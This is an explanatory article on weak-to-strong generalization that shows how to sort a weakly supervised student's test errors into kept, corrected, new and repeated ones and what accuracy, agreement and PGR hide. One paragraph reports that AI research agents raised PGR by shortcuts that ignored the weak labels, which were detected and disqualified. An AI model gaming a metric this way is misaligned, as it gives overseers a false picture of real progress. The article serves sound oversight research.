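# Sorting a weakly supervised student's errors into inherited, corrected and new ones

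## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained only on a less capable model's answers ends up answering more questions correctly than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect and designed the experiment for measuring it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Later researchers have largely kept that design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates its three steps and its score as the pipeline that subsequent work adopted.

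A few terms come up throughout. Developers *pretrain* a language model on a very large body of text, and then *finetune* it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. Each example pairs an input, say a passage with a question about it, with a *label*, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The *ground truth* is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct, normally the ones that came with the dataset. (Datasets contain mistakes, so "treat as correct" is the right strength of claim.)

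### The three models

The experiment needs three finetuned models. The first is the *weak supervisor*, a small pretrained model finetuned on ground-truth labels. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the weak supervisor on the first half, and used its answers to the questions in the second half as the *weak labels*. The split matters because a model that labelled its own training examples might have memorized many of the right answers, and its labels would overstate its real ability. For the same reason, they kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half.

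The second model, the *student*, is a larger pretrained model that researchers finetune on the second half of the data, using the weak labels instead of the true ones. Where the weak supervisor was wrong, the student trains on a wrong answer that isn't marked as wrong. In the language experiments, the weak labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so they also included the supervisor's confidence. The researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training too, by checking how well the student predicted the supervisor's answers on held-out examples.

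The third is the *ceiling model*, a second copy of the same large pretrained model, finetuned on ground truth. Researchers use it to estimate how well the strong model could do the task if its teacher made no mistakes. The name is slightly imprecise, since a student can score above the ceiling model.

Papers differ on which examples the ceiling model trains on. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) splits its data into three sets of 4,000 examples. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model both train on the first set with true labels, the student trains on the second with weak labels, and the third is for testing. The ceiling model and the student therefore differ in both their training examples and their labels. Training the ceiling model on the student's own examples with true labels would make a question-by-question comparison of the two models cleaner,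 because only the labels would differ.

Finally, all three models take the same *held-out test*, a set of questions that none of them trained on and for which the researchers have the ground truth. The researchers count errors on this test rather than on the training examples, where errors would reflect both what the student has learned about the task and which weak labels it has memorised.

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task:

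- 22 public language datasets, on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They turned every dataset into yes/no questions: a multiple-choice question became several items, each asking whether one candidate answer was correct. They also balanced the test sets, so that guessing gives 50%.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to produce the best next move. The weak supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test had 5,000.
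- Reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicts which of two replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such a model to score a chatbot's replies during training.

Each chess question has many possible wrong answers, while each question in the other tasks has only one. This matters for sorting errors because two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must have given the same answer.

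### Why anyone would train a model this way

Training a strong model on a weak model's labels is a stand-in for a situation in which no ground truth exists. Developers currently shape chatbots' behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces what they rated highly. That works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when they cannot, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for a person to check for safety or for faithfulness to the instructions. People would then be the weak supervisors. Nobody can yet run that experiment with systems far beyond human ability, but researchers can substitute a small model for the people and a larger model for the system they supervise. Because the researchers have the ground truth, they can check afterwards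 which errors passed to the larger model.

A student trained on weak labels might copy its supervisor's errors or avoid some of them. Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short public account of the work, says the student may simply learn to imitate all the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation. But the strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and it may have a good grasp of the task before it sees any weak labels. The labels would then only need to indicate which task is wanted, and fairly inaccurate labels could do that.

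Burns and colleagues name two gaps in the analogy that could make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas today's strong models weren't specifically trained to imitate small models. Pretraining also exposed today's models to human-written text on many of the test subjects, so the knowledge that the weak labels draw out was already stated plainly in the training data. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out.

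### Accuracy, agreement and the performance gap recovered

*Accuracy* is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling model 90% and the student 80%. The student has gained 10 points on its supervisor, out of the 20 points that separate the supervisor from the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, expresses this as a fraction:

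PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy) = (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5

A PGR of 0 means that the student is as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as the ceiling model, which is the same model trained on true labels. PGR is below 0 when the student is worse than the supervisor and above 1 when it beats the ceiling model. It becomes erratic when the supervisor and the ceiling model have similar accuracies. If these are 70% and 71%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 1.

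*Agreement* is the share of test questions on which the student and the weak supervisor give the same answer. Measuring it requires no ground truth. If agreement is 100%, the student has the same accuracy as the supervisor and PGR is 0. Below 100%, agreement alone does not determine the student's accuracy, because the student's answers may be right or wrong where they differ from the supervisor's.

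### What the first experiments found, and what followed

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which were pretrained but not further trained as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was low on reward modelling, at roughly 10% in most cases and almost never above 20%.

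Those figures come from plain finetuning on the weak labels. The researchers also tried adding an *auxiliary confidence loss*, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even where the weak label contradicts it. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The added term helped less, or made results worse, when the two models were close in size.

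The models were OpenAI's own, so outsiders could not repeat the work exactly, but some reproduced it with openly available models. The research group EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion) on 25 datasets. The group set aside four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect, because there was no gap to recover. PGR was above 0 on the other 21. The group then tried to improve the method by changing the training objective, discarding suspicious weak labels, and having the student relabel its own training data. None of these changes helped consistently. The confidence loss came closest to doing so, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test).

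EleutherAI computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve rather than from accuracy. This area is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item. It is a reasonable measure of how well a model ranks items, but it sets no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so it cannot by itself show which questions a model got right. Sorting errors therefore requires the individual predictions.

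A second reproduction, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), covered 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same datasets. It also measured the strong model before any training on weak labels. On average, that untrained model scored 75.1%, the weak supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. By those averages, the student recovered a little under half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. The supervisor was smaller than the untrained student but more accurate, because it had trained on the true labels.

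Methods have improved considerably since 2023, so the 10% figure from that year is a poor guide to what is possible now. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to train a filter that predicts which weak labels are reliable. On knowledge questions, mathematics and chess, students trained on the labels that pass the filter perform almost as well as students trained on true labels. Reward modelling has also improved. The best method in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) matches a model trained on true labels when the test data come from the same source as the training data, but falls an average of 5.45 points short when they come from a different source.

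Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running their own experiments for a further five days, reached 0.97. This success only partly generalized. The most effective method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the full technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says the gain was within the noise when the team applied one of the leading methods to a production-scale model. The copies of Claude were working only to raise PGR on held-out questions, and some of them found ways to do so without learning from the weak supervisor. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model pick that answer without using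 the weak labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, which could not have been identified from the score alone.

### Two students with the same score

PGR depends only on total scores, so even in an honest experiment it also fails to distinguish students that make different errors. Suppose the student again scores 80% and the supervisor 70%, on a test of 100 questions. One student might correct 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors and keep all 70 of its right answers. Another might correct 25 of the errors but get 15 of the 70 wrong. Both score 80% and have a PGR of 0.5, as would a student that corrected all 30 errors and got 20 of the 70 wrong.

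The first student correctly answers every question its supervisor does, so it could replace the supervisor without loss. But it repeats 20 of the supervisor's mistakes, which the supervisor would not notice when checking its work. The second student avoids most of the supervisor's mistakes but gets some questions wrong that the supervisor gets right. It disagrees with the supervisor on 40 questions and is right on 25 of them, but the supervisor has no obvious way to tell which 25.

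Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which the models predict numbers and the student is a linear learner. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The proof does not apply to finetuned language models, where training is not linear in the labels, but it shows that the size of a supervisor's error does not always determine how much of it a student inherits.

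We can tell the two students apart by checking, for each test question, whether the weak supervisor was right and whether the student was right. On a yes/no question, there are four possible outcomes. If both were right, the student has *kept* a correct answer. If only the student was right, the result is a *corrected error*. If only the supervisor was right, it is a *new error*. If both were wrong, it is a *repeated error*, because the student gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor. When a question has more than two possible answers, the student can also give a different wrong answer from its supervisor's.

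Calling an error "repeated" means only that the student's answer matches its supervisor's. The student may well have made the same error before it trained on any weak labels, in which case those labels did not cause it. An *inherited error* is a repeated error that the student makes because it trained on weak labels. Comparing the test answers of the student and its supervisor is not enough to identify one.

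## Building the table and computing the rates

A student's test answers cannot show what caused its errors, but they do show how those errors line up with the weak supervisor's. Counting them takes five steps:

1. Choose test questions that neither the weak supervisor nor the student trained on, and for which the true answers are available.
2. For each question, record the weak supervisor's answer, the student's answer and the true answer.
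3. Where a model gives a probability, turn it into an answer using a fixed threshold.
4. Count the questions in each cell: kept, corrected error, new error and repeated error.
5. Divide the counts to get the correction rate, the imitation rate and the new-error rate.

The last two steps are arithmetic. The first three involve choices that can change the counts.

### Which questions to use

The weak supervisor may have memorised the answers to its own training questions, which would leave few weak errors to sort.

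Building the table from the student's training questions would take almost no extra work, because in the design of Burns and colleagues researchers already have a weak label and a true answer for each one. But if the supervisor wrongly labelled one of these questions "yes" and the student also answers "yes", the student may simply have memorised the label it was trained on. Its error would then be little evidence of how it would answer other questions.

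The student is not trained on the supervisor's answers to held-out questions. If it still gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, then unless the match is a coincidence, it has learned some pattern that produces the error, such as treating longer answers as correct. It may have learned the pattern in pretraining or from the weak labels, and it will probably make similar errors on other new questions.

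Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels that illustrate the difference between random and systematic errors. In one set, they flipped the true answers to randomly chosen questions. Those questions have no pattern in common, so a student could repeat the errors only by memorising them, and would make the same kind of error on held-out questions only by chance. In another set, they flipped the answers to the longest questions. A student that learned this pattern would also get long held-out questions wrong.

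The held-out questions that Burns and colleagues used to decide when to stop training are also unsuitable. Neither model trained on them, but the researchers kept the version of the student that agreed most with the supervisor on these questions, so the measured agreement is likely to be slightly too high. A separate test set avoids this problem if it also excludes questions closely related to the training questions.

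### Recording the answers

The record should have one row per question, with the three answers side by side. Burns and colleagues saved the weak supervisor's answers on the test set as well as on the student's training data, which let them measure agreement. In their language tasks, a row would be a single yes/no item, so a multiple-choice question would take several rows.

If a model gives the probability of "yes", the usual rule is to count anything above 0.5 as "yes". The same threshold works for reward modelling, where the model scores two replies and the difference between the scores determines the probability that the second is better. That probability is above 0.5 when the second reply scores higher. In chess, the models produce a move rather than a probability, and Burns and colleagues always took the most likely move. If they had sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities,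 a puzzle could have landed in a different cell of the table from one run to the next.

Researchers should fix the threshold before they look at the true answers, because moving it changes the counts. Suppose the true answer is "yes", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and the student gives it 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, this is a corrected error. At 0.4, both models are right and the answer is kept. At 0.6, both are wrong and it is a repeated error. A threshold other than 0.5 can make sense, for instance when "yes" is rarely the true answer, but researchers should then choose it using separate questions and report it.

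During training, the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses a moving threshold, set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". On a test, such a threshold would make a question's cell in the table depend on which other questions were in the same batch.

Some weak supervisors do not answer every question. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) includes an experiment in which the supervisor is a crude rule for judging film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. Reviews without a label belong in none of the table's cells and are better reported separately. Treating a missing label as a wrong answer would count every such review that the student judges correctly as a corrected error.

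### From counts to rates

Each question goes into a cell according to which of the two models answered it correctly:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak supervisor right** | Kept (K) | New error (N) |
| **Weak supervisor wrong** | Corrected error (C) | Repeated error (R) |

The letters stand for shares of all the test questions, so with two possible answers K + C + N + R = 1. When there are more than two, the models can also be wrong in different ways, and those questions need a cell of their own, *differently wrong* (D). The rates are:

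Correction rate = C / (C + R + D)

Imitation rate = R / (C + R + D)

New-error rate = N / (K + N)

The correction and imitation rates are fractions of the questions the weak supervisor got wrong, and the new-error rate is a fraction of the questions it got right. On yes/no questions D is zero, so the correction and imitation rates add up to 1 and reporting either is enough.

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The student gets 640 of those 700 right, and 140 of the 300. The cells are K = 0.64, N = 0.06, C = 0.14 and R = 0.16. The correction rate is 140/300, or 47%, the imitation rate is 160/300, or 53%, and the new-error rate is 60/700, or 8.6%. Although the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors and adds new ones, its accuracy is 78%, eight points above the supervisor's.

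### How the cells add up to the familiar scores

Adding the cells in pairs gives the scores that papers usually publish:

Weak accuracy = K + N

Student accuracy = K + C

Agreement = K + R

The third line holds for any number of possible answers, because two models that are wrong in different ways do not agree. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the *net gain*:

Student accuracy − weak accuracy = C − N

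In the example this is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. A student beats its supervisor exactly when it corrects more errors than it adds.

Agreement minus weak accuracy equals R − N. Since N cannot be negative, R must be at least as large as this difference. In the example, agreement is 80% and weak accuracy is 70%, so the student repeats the supervisor's error on at least 10% of the questions (the actual figure is 16%). Burns and colleagues noticed that agreement was often well above weak accuracy, and concluded that the student was imitating some of its supervisor's errors. The difference does imply that the student repeated some of those errors, but not that it did so by imitation.

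Agreement minus student accuracy equals R − C. When agreement falls below the student's accuracy, as Burns and colleagues saw in a few settings with the confidence loss, the student must be correcting more of the supervisor's errors than it repeats.

One more identity holds when there are only two possible answers. The student's errors are N + R, the supervisor's are C + R, and the two models disagree on C + N. Therefore:

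Student error = weak error + disagreement − 2C

This sharpens the bound that Lang and colleagues start from, which is that the student's error cannot exceed the weak error plus the disagreement. The bound always holds but is usually far too high, because it counts each corrected error twice, once as a weak error and once as a disagreement, although the student's error does not include it at all. In the example, the bound is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, while the student's actual error is 0.22. The difference is 0.28, or twice C.

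### Rebuilding the table from three published numbers

Many papers do not publish the cells. If the questions have only two possible answers, a reader can recover them from the weak accuracy (Aw), the student accuracy (As) and the agreement (G). Adding the three together counts K three times and each of the other cells once:

Aw + As + G = 3K + C + N + R = 2K + 1

The last step uses the fact that the four cells add up to 1. Solving for K, and then subtracting K from each score in turn, gives:

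K = (Aw + As + G − 1) / 2

C = (1 + As − Aw − G) / 2

N = (1 + Aw − As − G) / 2

R = (1 + G − Aw − As) / 2

Suppose a paper reports a weak accuracy of 65%, a student accuracy of 74% and an agreement of 79% on 2,000 yes/no questions. Then K = (0.65 + 0.74 + 0.79 − 1) / 2 = 0.59, which gives C = 0.15, N = 0.06 and R = 0.20. The student kept 1,180 right answers, corrected 300 errors, added 120 and repeated 400. Its correction rate is 300/700, or 43%, and its new-error rate is 120/1,300, or 9%.

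The three numbers must describe the same two models on the same questions with the same thresholds. A negative cell is a sign that they do not, or that the questions have more than two possible answers. For example, if the accuracies are 70% and 80%, an agreement of 92% is impossible, because models whose scores differ by ten points must disagree on at least 10% of the questions. The formula for N gives −0.01 in this case.

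The formulas work on averages over several datasets or training runs, provided all three numbers average over the same ones with the same weights. They only add, subtract and halve, so averaged inputs give the average of each cell. Medians are unreliable inputs because the supervisor's median may come from a different dataset than the student's. Burns and colleagues, for example, plot median accuracy across their language datasets.

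When a paper rounds its scores to whole percentages, each score may be off by up to half a point, and a cell computed from them may be off by up to three quarters of a point. That error is harmless if the cell holds 20% of the questions but serious if it holds 2%.

Some papers report agreement separately for the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong, as Burns and colleagues do in a plot. Agreement on the questions it got wrong is the imitation rate, and agreement on those it got right is 1 minus the new-error rate. When there are two possible answers, these two figures and the weak accuracy also determine the whole table.

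### Flips: the vocabulary of model updates

The same four outcomes occur when engineers replace one version of a model with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define a *negative flip* as a test example that the old model classifies correctly and the new one incorrectly, and a *positive flip* as the reverse. If we treat the weak supervisor as the old model and the student as the new one, a negative flip is a new error and a positive flip is a corrected error.

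The new model in an update normally trains on true labels, whereas the student trains on its predecessor's answers. The definitions still apply because they depend only on the test answers, but the typical numbers may differ.

Yan and colleagues define the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test examples, so it equals N and measures how often a user will meet a new mistake. The new-error rate divides by only the examples that the old model, here the supervisor, got right, so it measures how likely the student is to get one of those examples wrong. It can be much higher than the negative flip rate when the supervisor is weak. If N is 5%, the new-error rate is 5.6% for a supervisor with 90% accuracy and 10% for one with 50% accuracy.

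They also report a *relative negative flip rate*, which is N divided by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. That product is the share of negative flips expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. A relative rate below 100% means the new model is less likely to fail on inputs the old one got right than on inputs overall.

One of their updates shows how much more we can learn with the flip rate than from the two error rates alone. The old model was ResNet-18, a small image classifier with an error of 30.24% on the ImageNet photographs. The new one was the larger ResNet-50, with an error of 25.85%. The error fell by 4.39 points and the negative flip rate was 4.89%, so by the net-gain identity, positive flips were 4.39 + 4.89 = 9.28% of the images. The new model thus corrected 31% of the old model's errors and lost 7% of its right answers. The relative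 rate was 27%. The formulas based on agreement would not have worked here because ImageNet has 1,000 categories. With the negative flip rate instead, we can work out everything except how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

The net-gain identity also implies that any method that reduces a student's new errors (negative flips) without raising its accuracy must reduce its corrections (positive flips) by at least as much. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to replace another ResNet-18, and got a negative flip rate of 6.44%. They then added a term to the training objective that pulled the new model's outputs towards the old model's, six times as strongly on images that the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips fell to 2.35%, but the new model's error hardly changed (30.47% instead of 30.29%), so positive flips must have fallen as well, from 6.39% to 2.12%.

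Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, use this vocabulary for models that developers retrain as they collect more labelled data. They found that accuracy rose with more data on two image datasets, but the negative flip rate fell on the simpler one, which has 10 categories, and rose on the one with 100. Rising accuracy does not guarantee fewer new errors, because corrected errors may be rising faster.

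Benkert and colleagues treat every changed prediction as a flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is correct only when there are two possible answers. With 100 categories, a model can replace one wrong answer with another, so it is safer to compare each model's answers with the true answers than to count changed predictions. Some papers also measure flips on training data. Yan and colleagues define flips on test examples, but when they checked the training images, they found a higher flip rate than on the validation images, even though a model might be expected to lose fewer right answers on examples it had trained on. A table built from training questions can therefore be misleading about new errors as well as repeated ones.

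### Pseudolabels: the vocabulary of weak-supervision theory

Theorists of weak supervision call the weak labels *pseudolabels* and begin by dividing the examples into those with correct pseudolabels and those with incorrect ones. Lang and colleagues write these subsets as S-good and S-bad. They are the two rows of the table, and the student's answers divide each into two cells:

| Cell | Model updates | Weak-supervision theory |
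|---|---|---|
| Kept (K) | Both correct | Correctly pseudolabelled, student right |
| New error (N) | Negative flip | Correctly pseudolabelled, student wrong |
| Corrected error (C) | Positive flip | Incorrectly pseudolabelled, student right |
| Repeated error (R) or differently wrong (D) | Both wrong | Incorrectly pseudolabelled, student wrong |

The theory mostly uses probabilities within a subset. The correction rate is the probability that the student is right on an example from S-bad, and the new-error rate is the probability that it is wrong on an example from S-good. Each rate is a fraction of its own subset, while the negative flip rate is a fraction of all the questions. Lang and colleagues use *pseudolabel correction* to mean that the student is more accurate than its pseudolabels, or that C is larger than N. A student that corrects many individual errors does not achieve this if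 it makes at least as many new ones.

Their film-review experiment is an example. They report the weak error, the disagreement and the student's error separately for reviews that are truly negative and truly positive, counting only reviews that the "incredible" or "horrible" rule labels. The identities hold within any subset of the questions, so we can rebuild a table for each kind of review. The rows from "Corrected errors" down are calculated from the first three:

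| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak error | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Student error | 4% | 35% |
| Corrected errors (C) | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| New errors (N) | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| Repeated errors (R) | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Correction rate | 86% | 41% |
| New-error rate | 3% | 23% |

On positive reviews, the student corrected about two fifths of the rule's errors but added slightly more new ones than it corrected, so it was less accurate than the rule. These cells are approximate because Lang and colleagues give the worst result from five training runs for both the disagreement and the student's error, and the two may come from different runs. The published figures are also rounded, which matters most for the 1.5% of repeated errors on negative reviews.

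Lang and colleagues' theory offers an explanation for the difference between the two columns by setting a lower limit on the correction rate. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The theory assumes a property called *expansion*, which means that if the student is right on some share of the correctly pseudolabelled reviews, the neighbours of those reviews make up at least *c* times that share of the incorrectly pseudolabelled ones. It also assumes that the student gives neighbours the same answer, so that its right answers carry over to the mislabelled reviews, and that it fits the weak labels well enough. Under these assumptions, the correction rate must be at least *c* times (1 − new-error rate).

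They estimated *c* at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. Given the new-error rates in the table, the correction rates should be at least 82% and 38%, respectively. The rebuilt values are 86% and 41%, both just above these limits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimates of *c* come from a search that may have missed the least favourable cases, and a real student does not answer every paraphrase alike. But it suggests why one student, trained once on one set of weak labels, could correct most of the errors in one class and fewer than half in the other.

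## What accuracy, gap recovered and agreement hide

In terms of the table's cells, PGR is the net gain divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling:

PGR = (C − N) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Corrected and new errors enter this formula only through their difference. If a student corrects 50 more errors and adds 50 new ones, its PGR stays the same.

### Three students with a PGR of 0.5

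Take a test of 1,000 yes/no questions on which the weak supervisor gets 700 right and the ceiling model gets 900 right. Three students, X, Y and Z, each get 800 right, so each has a PGR of 100/200 = 0.5. Their errors could still look like this:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| New errors | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Repeated errors | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Agreement | 90% | 70% | 60% |
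| Correction rate | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| New-error rate | 0% | 14% | 21% |

Accuracy and PGR cannot distinguish these students, but agreement can, because agreement and the two accuracies together determine every cell of a yes/no table. Agreement alone is much less informative. A student that agrees with this supervisor on 70% of the questions could have any accuracy from 40%, if all 300 disagreements are new errors, to 100%, if they are all corrected ones.

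A PGR of 0 is just as ambiguous, because a student that corrected 150 of its supervisor's errors and added 150 new ones would get the same score as a perfect copy of the supervisor. Models commonly have equal accuracy but make different errors. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other could add new errors on up to 5.2% of the images without changing accuracy.

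Large language models show the same cancellation when only the prompt changes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but it fell by an average of 19.7 points on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but it fell by 10 points on its worst tenth. The researchers ran every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, then subtracted the change expected from random variation between runs, so chance alone does not explain the falls.

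Their main measure, the average size of the change regardless of direction, corresponds to C + N, and the change in accuracy corresponds to C − N. For GPT-4.1, the average size was 4.3 points and the change in accuracy was zero, so roughly two points of gains cancelled two points of losses.

### How far two accuracies narrow the cells

A small image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much a published PGR can omit. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student used DINO ViT-B/8, a vision model pretrained on images without labels. The researchers left DINO unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, using AlexNet's answers to 40,000 ImageNet photographs as labels. On another 10,000 photographs, AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%.

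The following bounds are calculated from those figures, and Burns and colleagues do not report them. The net gain is 64.2 − 56.6 = 7.6 points, so the student must have corrected AlexNet's errors on at least 7.6% of the photographs, and at most on the 43.4% that AlexNet got wrong. The correction rate is therefore between 7.6/43.4 = 17.5% and 100%. New errors are 7.6 points fewer than corrected ones, so they make up between 0% and 35.8% of the photographs. These ranges correspond to 760 to 4,340 corrected errors and 0 to 3,580 new ones.

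The upper end is a mathematical limit that no real student would come near. To reach it, a student would have to classify correctly every photograph that AlexNet got wrong, while failing on 63% of those that AlexNet got right. Under the mild assumption that the student is at least as likely to be right where AlexNet was right as where AlexNet was wrong, its correction rate cannot exceed its overall accuracy of 64.2%, and new errors cannot exceed 20.3 points.

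In the terms used for model updates, this assumption means that the relative negative flip rate is at most 100%. When Yan and colleagues retrained a classifier of the same design in the ordinary way, the relative rate was about 30% on both of their image datasets. If it were also 30% here, the DINO student would have added about 6 percentage points of new errors and corrected about 14, for a correction rate of roughly 32%. That is only a guess, since their classifiers trained on true labels and the DINO student did not. Even if the relative rate is at most 100%, the student could have corrected anywhere from 17.5% to 64.2% of AlexNet's errors.

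The same experiment had another student, built on a smaller DINO model called ResNet-50. It scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. Its PGR is higher than the ViT-B/8 student's, although its accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Its ceiling is only 7.1 points above AlexNet's accuracy, compared with 18.3 points for the larger model, so a smaller gain closes a larger share of the gap. PGR is the right score for measuring how much of a model's ability the weak labels drew out, but someone using it to choose between these two classifiers would pick the less accurate one.

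### What agreement shows

Weak accuracy is K + N, student accuracy is K + C, and agreement is K + R, so ranking the three scores also ranks N, C and R. Student X has 90% agreement and 80% accuracy, and its supervisor has 70% accuracy, so the student repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it corrects, and corrects more errors than it introduces. This method works for any number of possible answers.

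Two comparisons matter most for reading published results:

- Agreement is above weak accuracy exactly when repeated errors outnumber new errors (R > N).
- Agreement is below student accuracy exactly when corrected errors outnumber repeated errors (C > R).

Burns and colleagues read agreement above the weak accuracy as a sign of imitation, but a student without this pattern can still repeat many errors. Y's agreement equals the weak accuracy of 70%, yet Y repeats a third of the supervisor's errors. Repeated errors raise agreement and new errors lower it, so a student can lose this warning sign by getting worse. If X failed on 200 more of the questions that its supervisor got right, its agreement would drop from 90% to 70%. It would still repeat the same 200 errors, and its accuracy would fall to 60%.

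Burns and colleagues describe a student that shows the second pattern as fitting the true concept better than it fits the weak labels it trained on. This is correct as a description of how often the answers match. On yes/no questions, it means that the student has corrected more than half of the supervisor's errors. But it doesn't show how many new errors the student makes, and it can be true of a student that is less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose a student corrects 160 of the 300 weak errors, repeats the other 140 and adds 200 new ones. Its accuracy is 66% and its agreement with the supervisor is 64%, so it matches the truth more often than it matches the supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy is 70%, however, and the student's PGR is −0.2.

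Some theoretical work can be read to mean that disagreement is a good sign in itself. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, when the models predict numbers, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the expected gain to the expected disagreement under weaker assumptions.

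These results do not carry over to counts of right and wrong answers. The gain in accuracy is C − N and the disagreement is at least C + N, so the two can be equal only if the student makes no new errors. X meets that condition, and its gain and disagreement are both 10%. Y and Z also gain 10%, but their disagreements are 30% and 40%. This does not contradict the theorems, which measure disagreement as a distance between the models' numerical outputs, because those outputs can change a lot without changing any yes/no answer.

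For classification, Yao and colleagues prove a bound closer to the table's arithmetic. The student's loss can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so disagreement allows as much decline as improvement. They also point out that training on weak labels reduces disagreement, and therefore reduces the student's maximum possible gain.

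### Small gaps and mixed averages

Dividing by the gap between supervisor and ceiling also magnifies any uncertainty in the student's accuracy. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student's accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, which implies a gap of about 21 points. If the gap were one point, the same uncertainty in accuracy would make the PGR uncertain by ±0.9.

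Gaps that small occur in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where the open model Mistral-7B supervises Llama3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the supervisor scores 11.6% and the ceiling model 12.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the supervisor scores 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%, and the paper declares PGR invalid. This is right, because a negative gap gives better students lower scores. A student at 90.0%, better than both models, would get a PGR of −2, and a student at 88.5%, worse than both, would get +3.

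PGRs are also hard to compare across supervisors, because each supervisor has its own gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses PGR to show that its method beats plain finetuning on weak labels, but adds that how PGR varies across weak models offers no meaningful insight.

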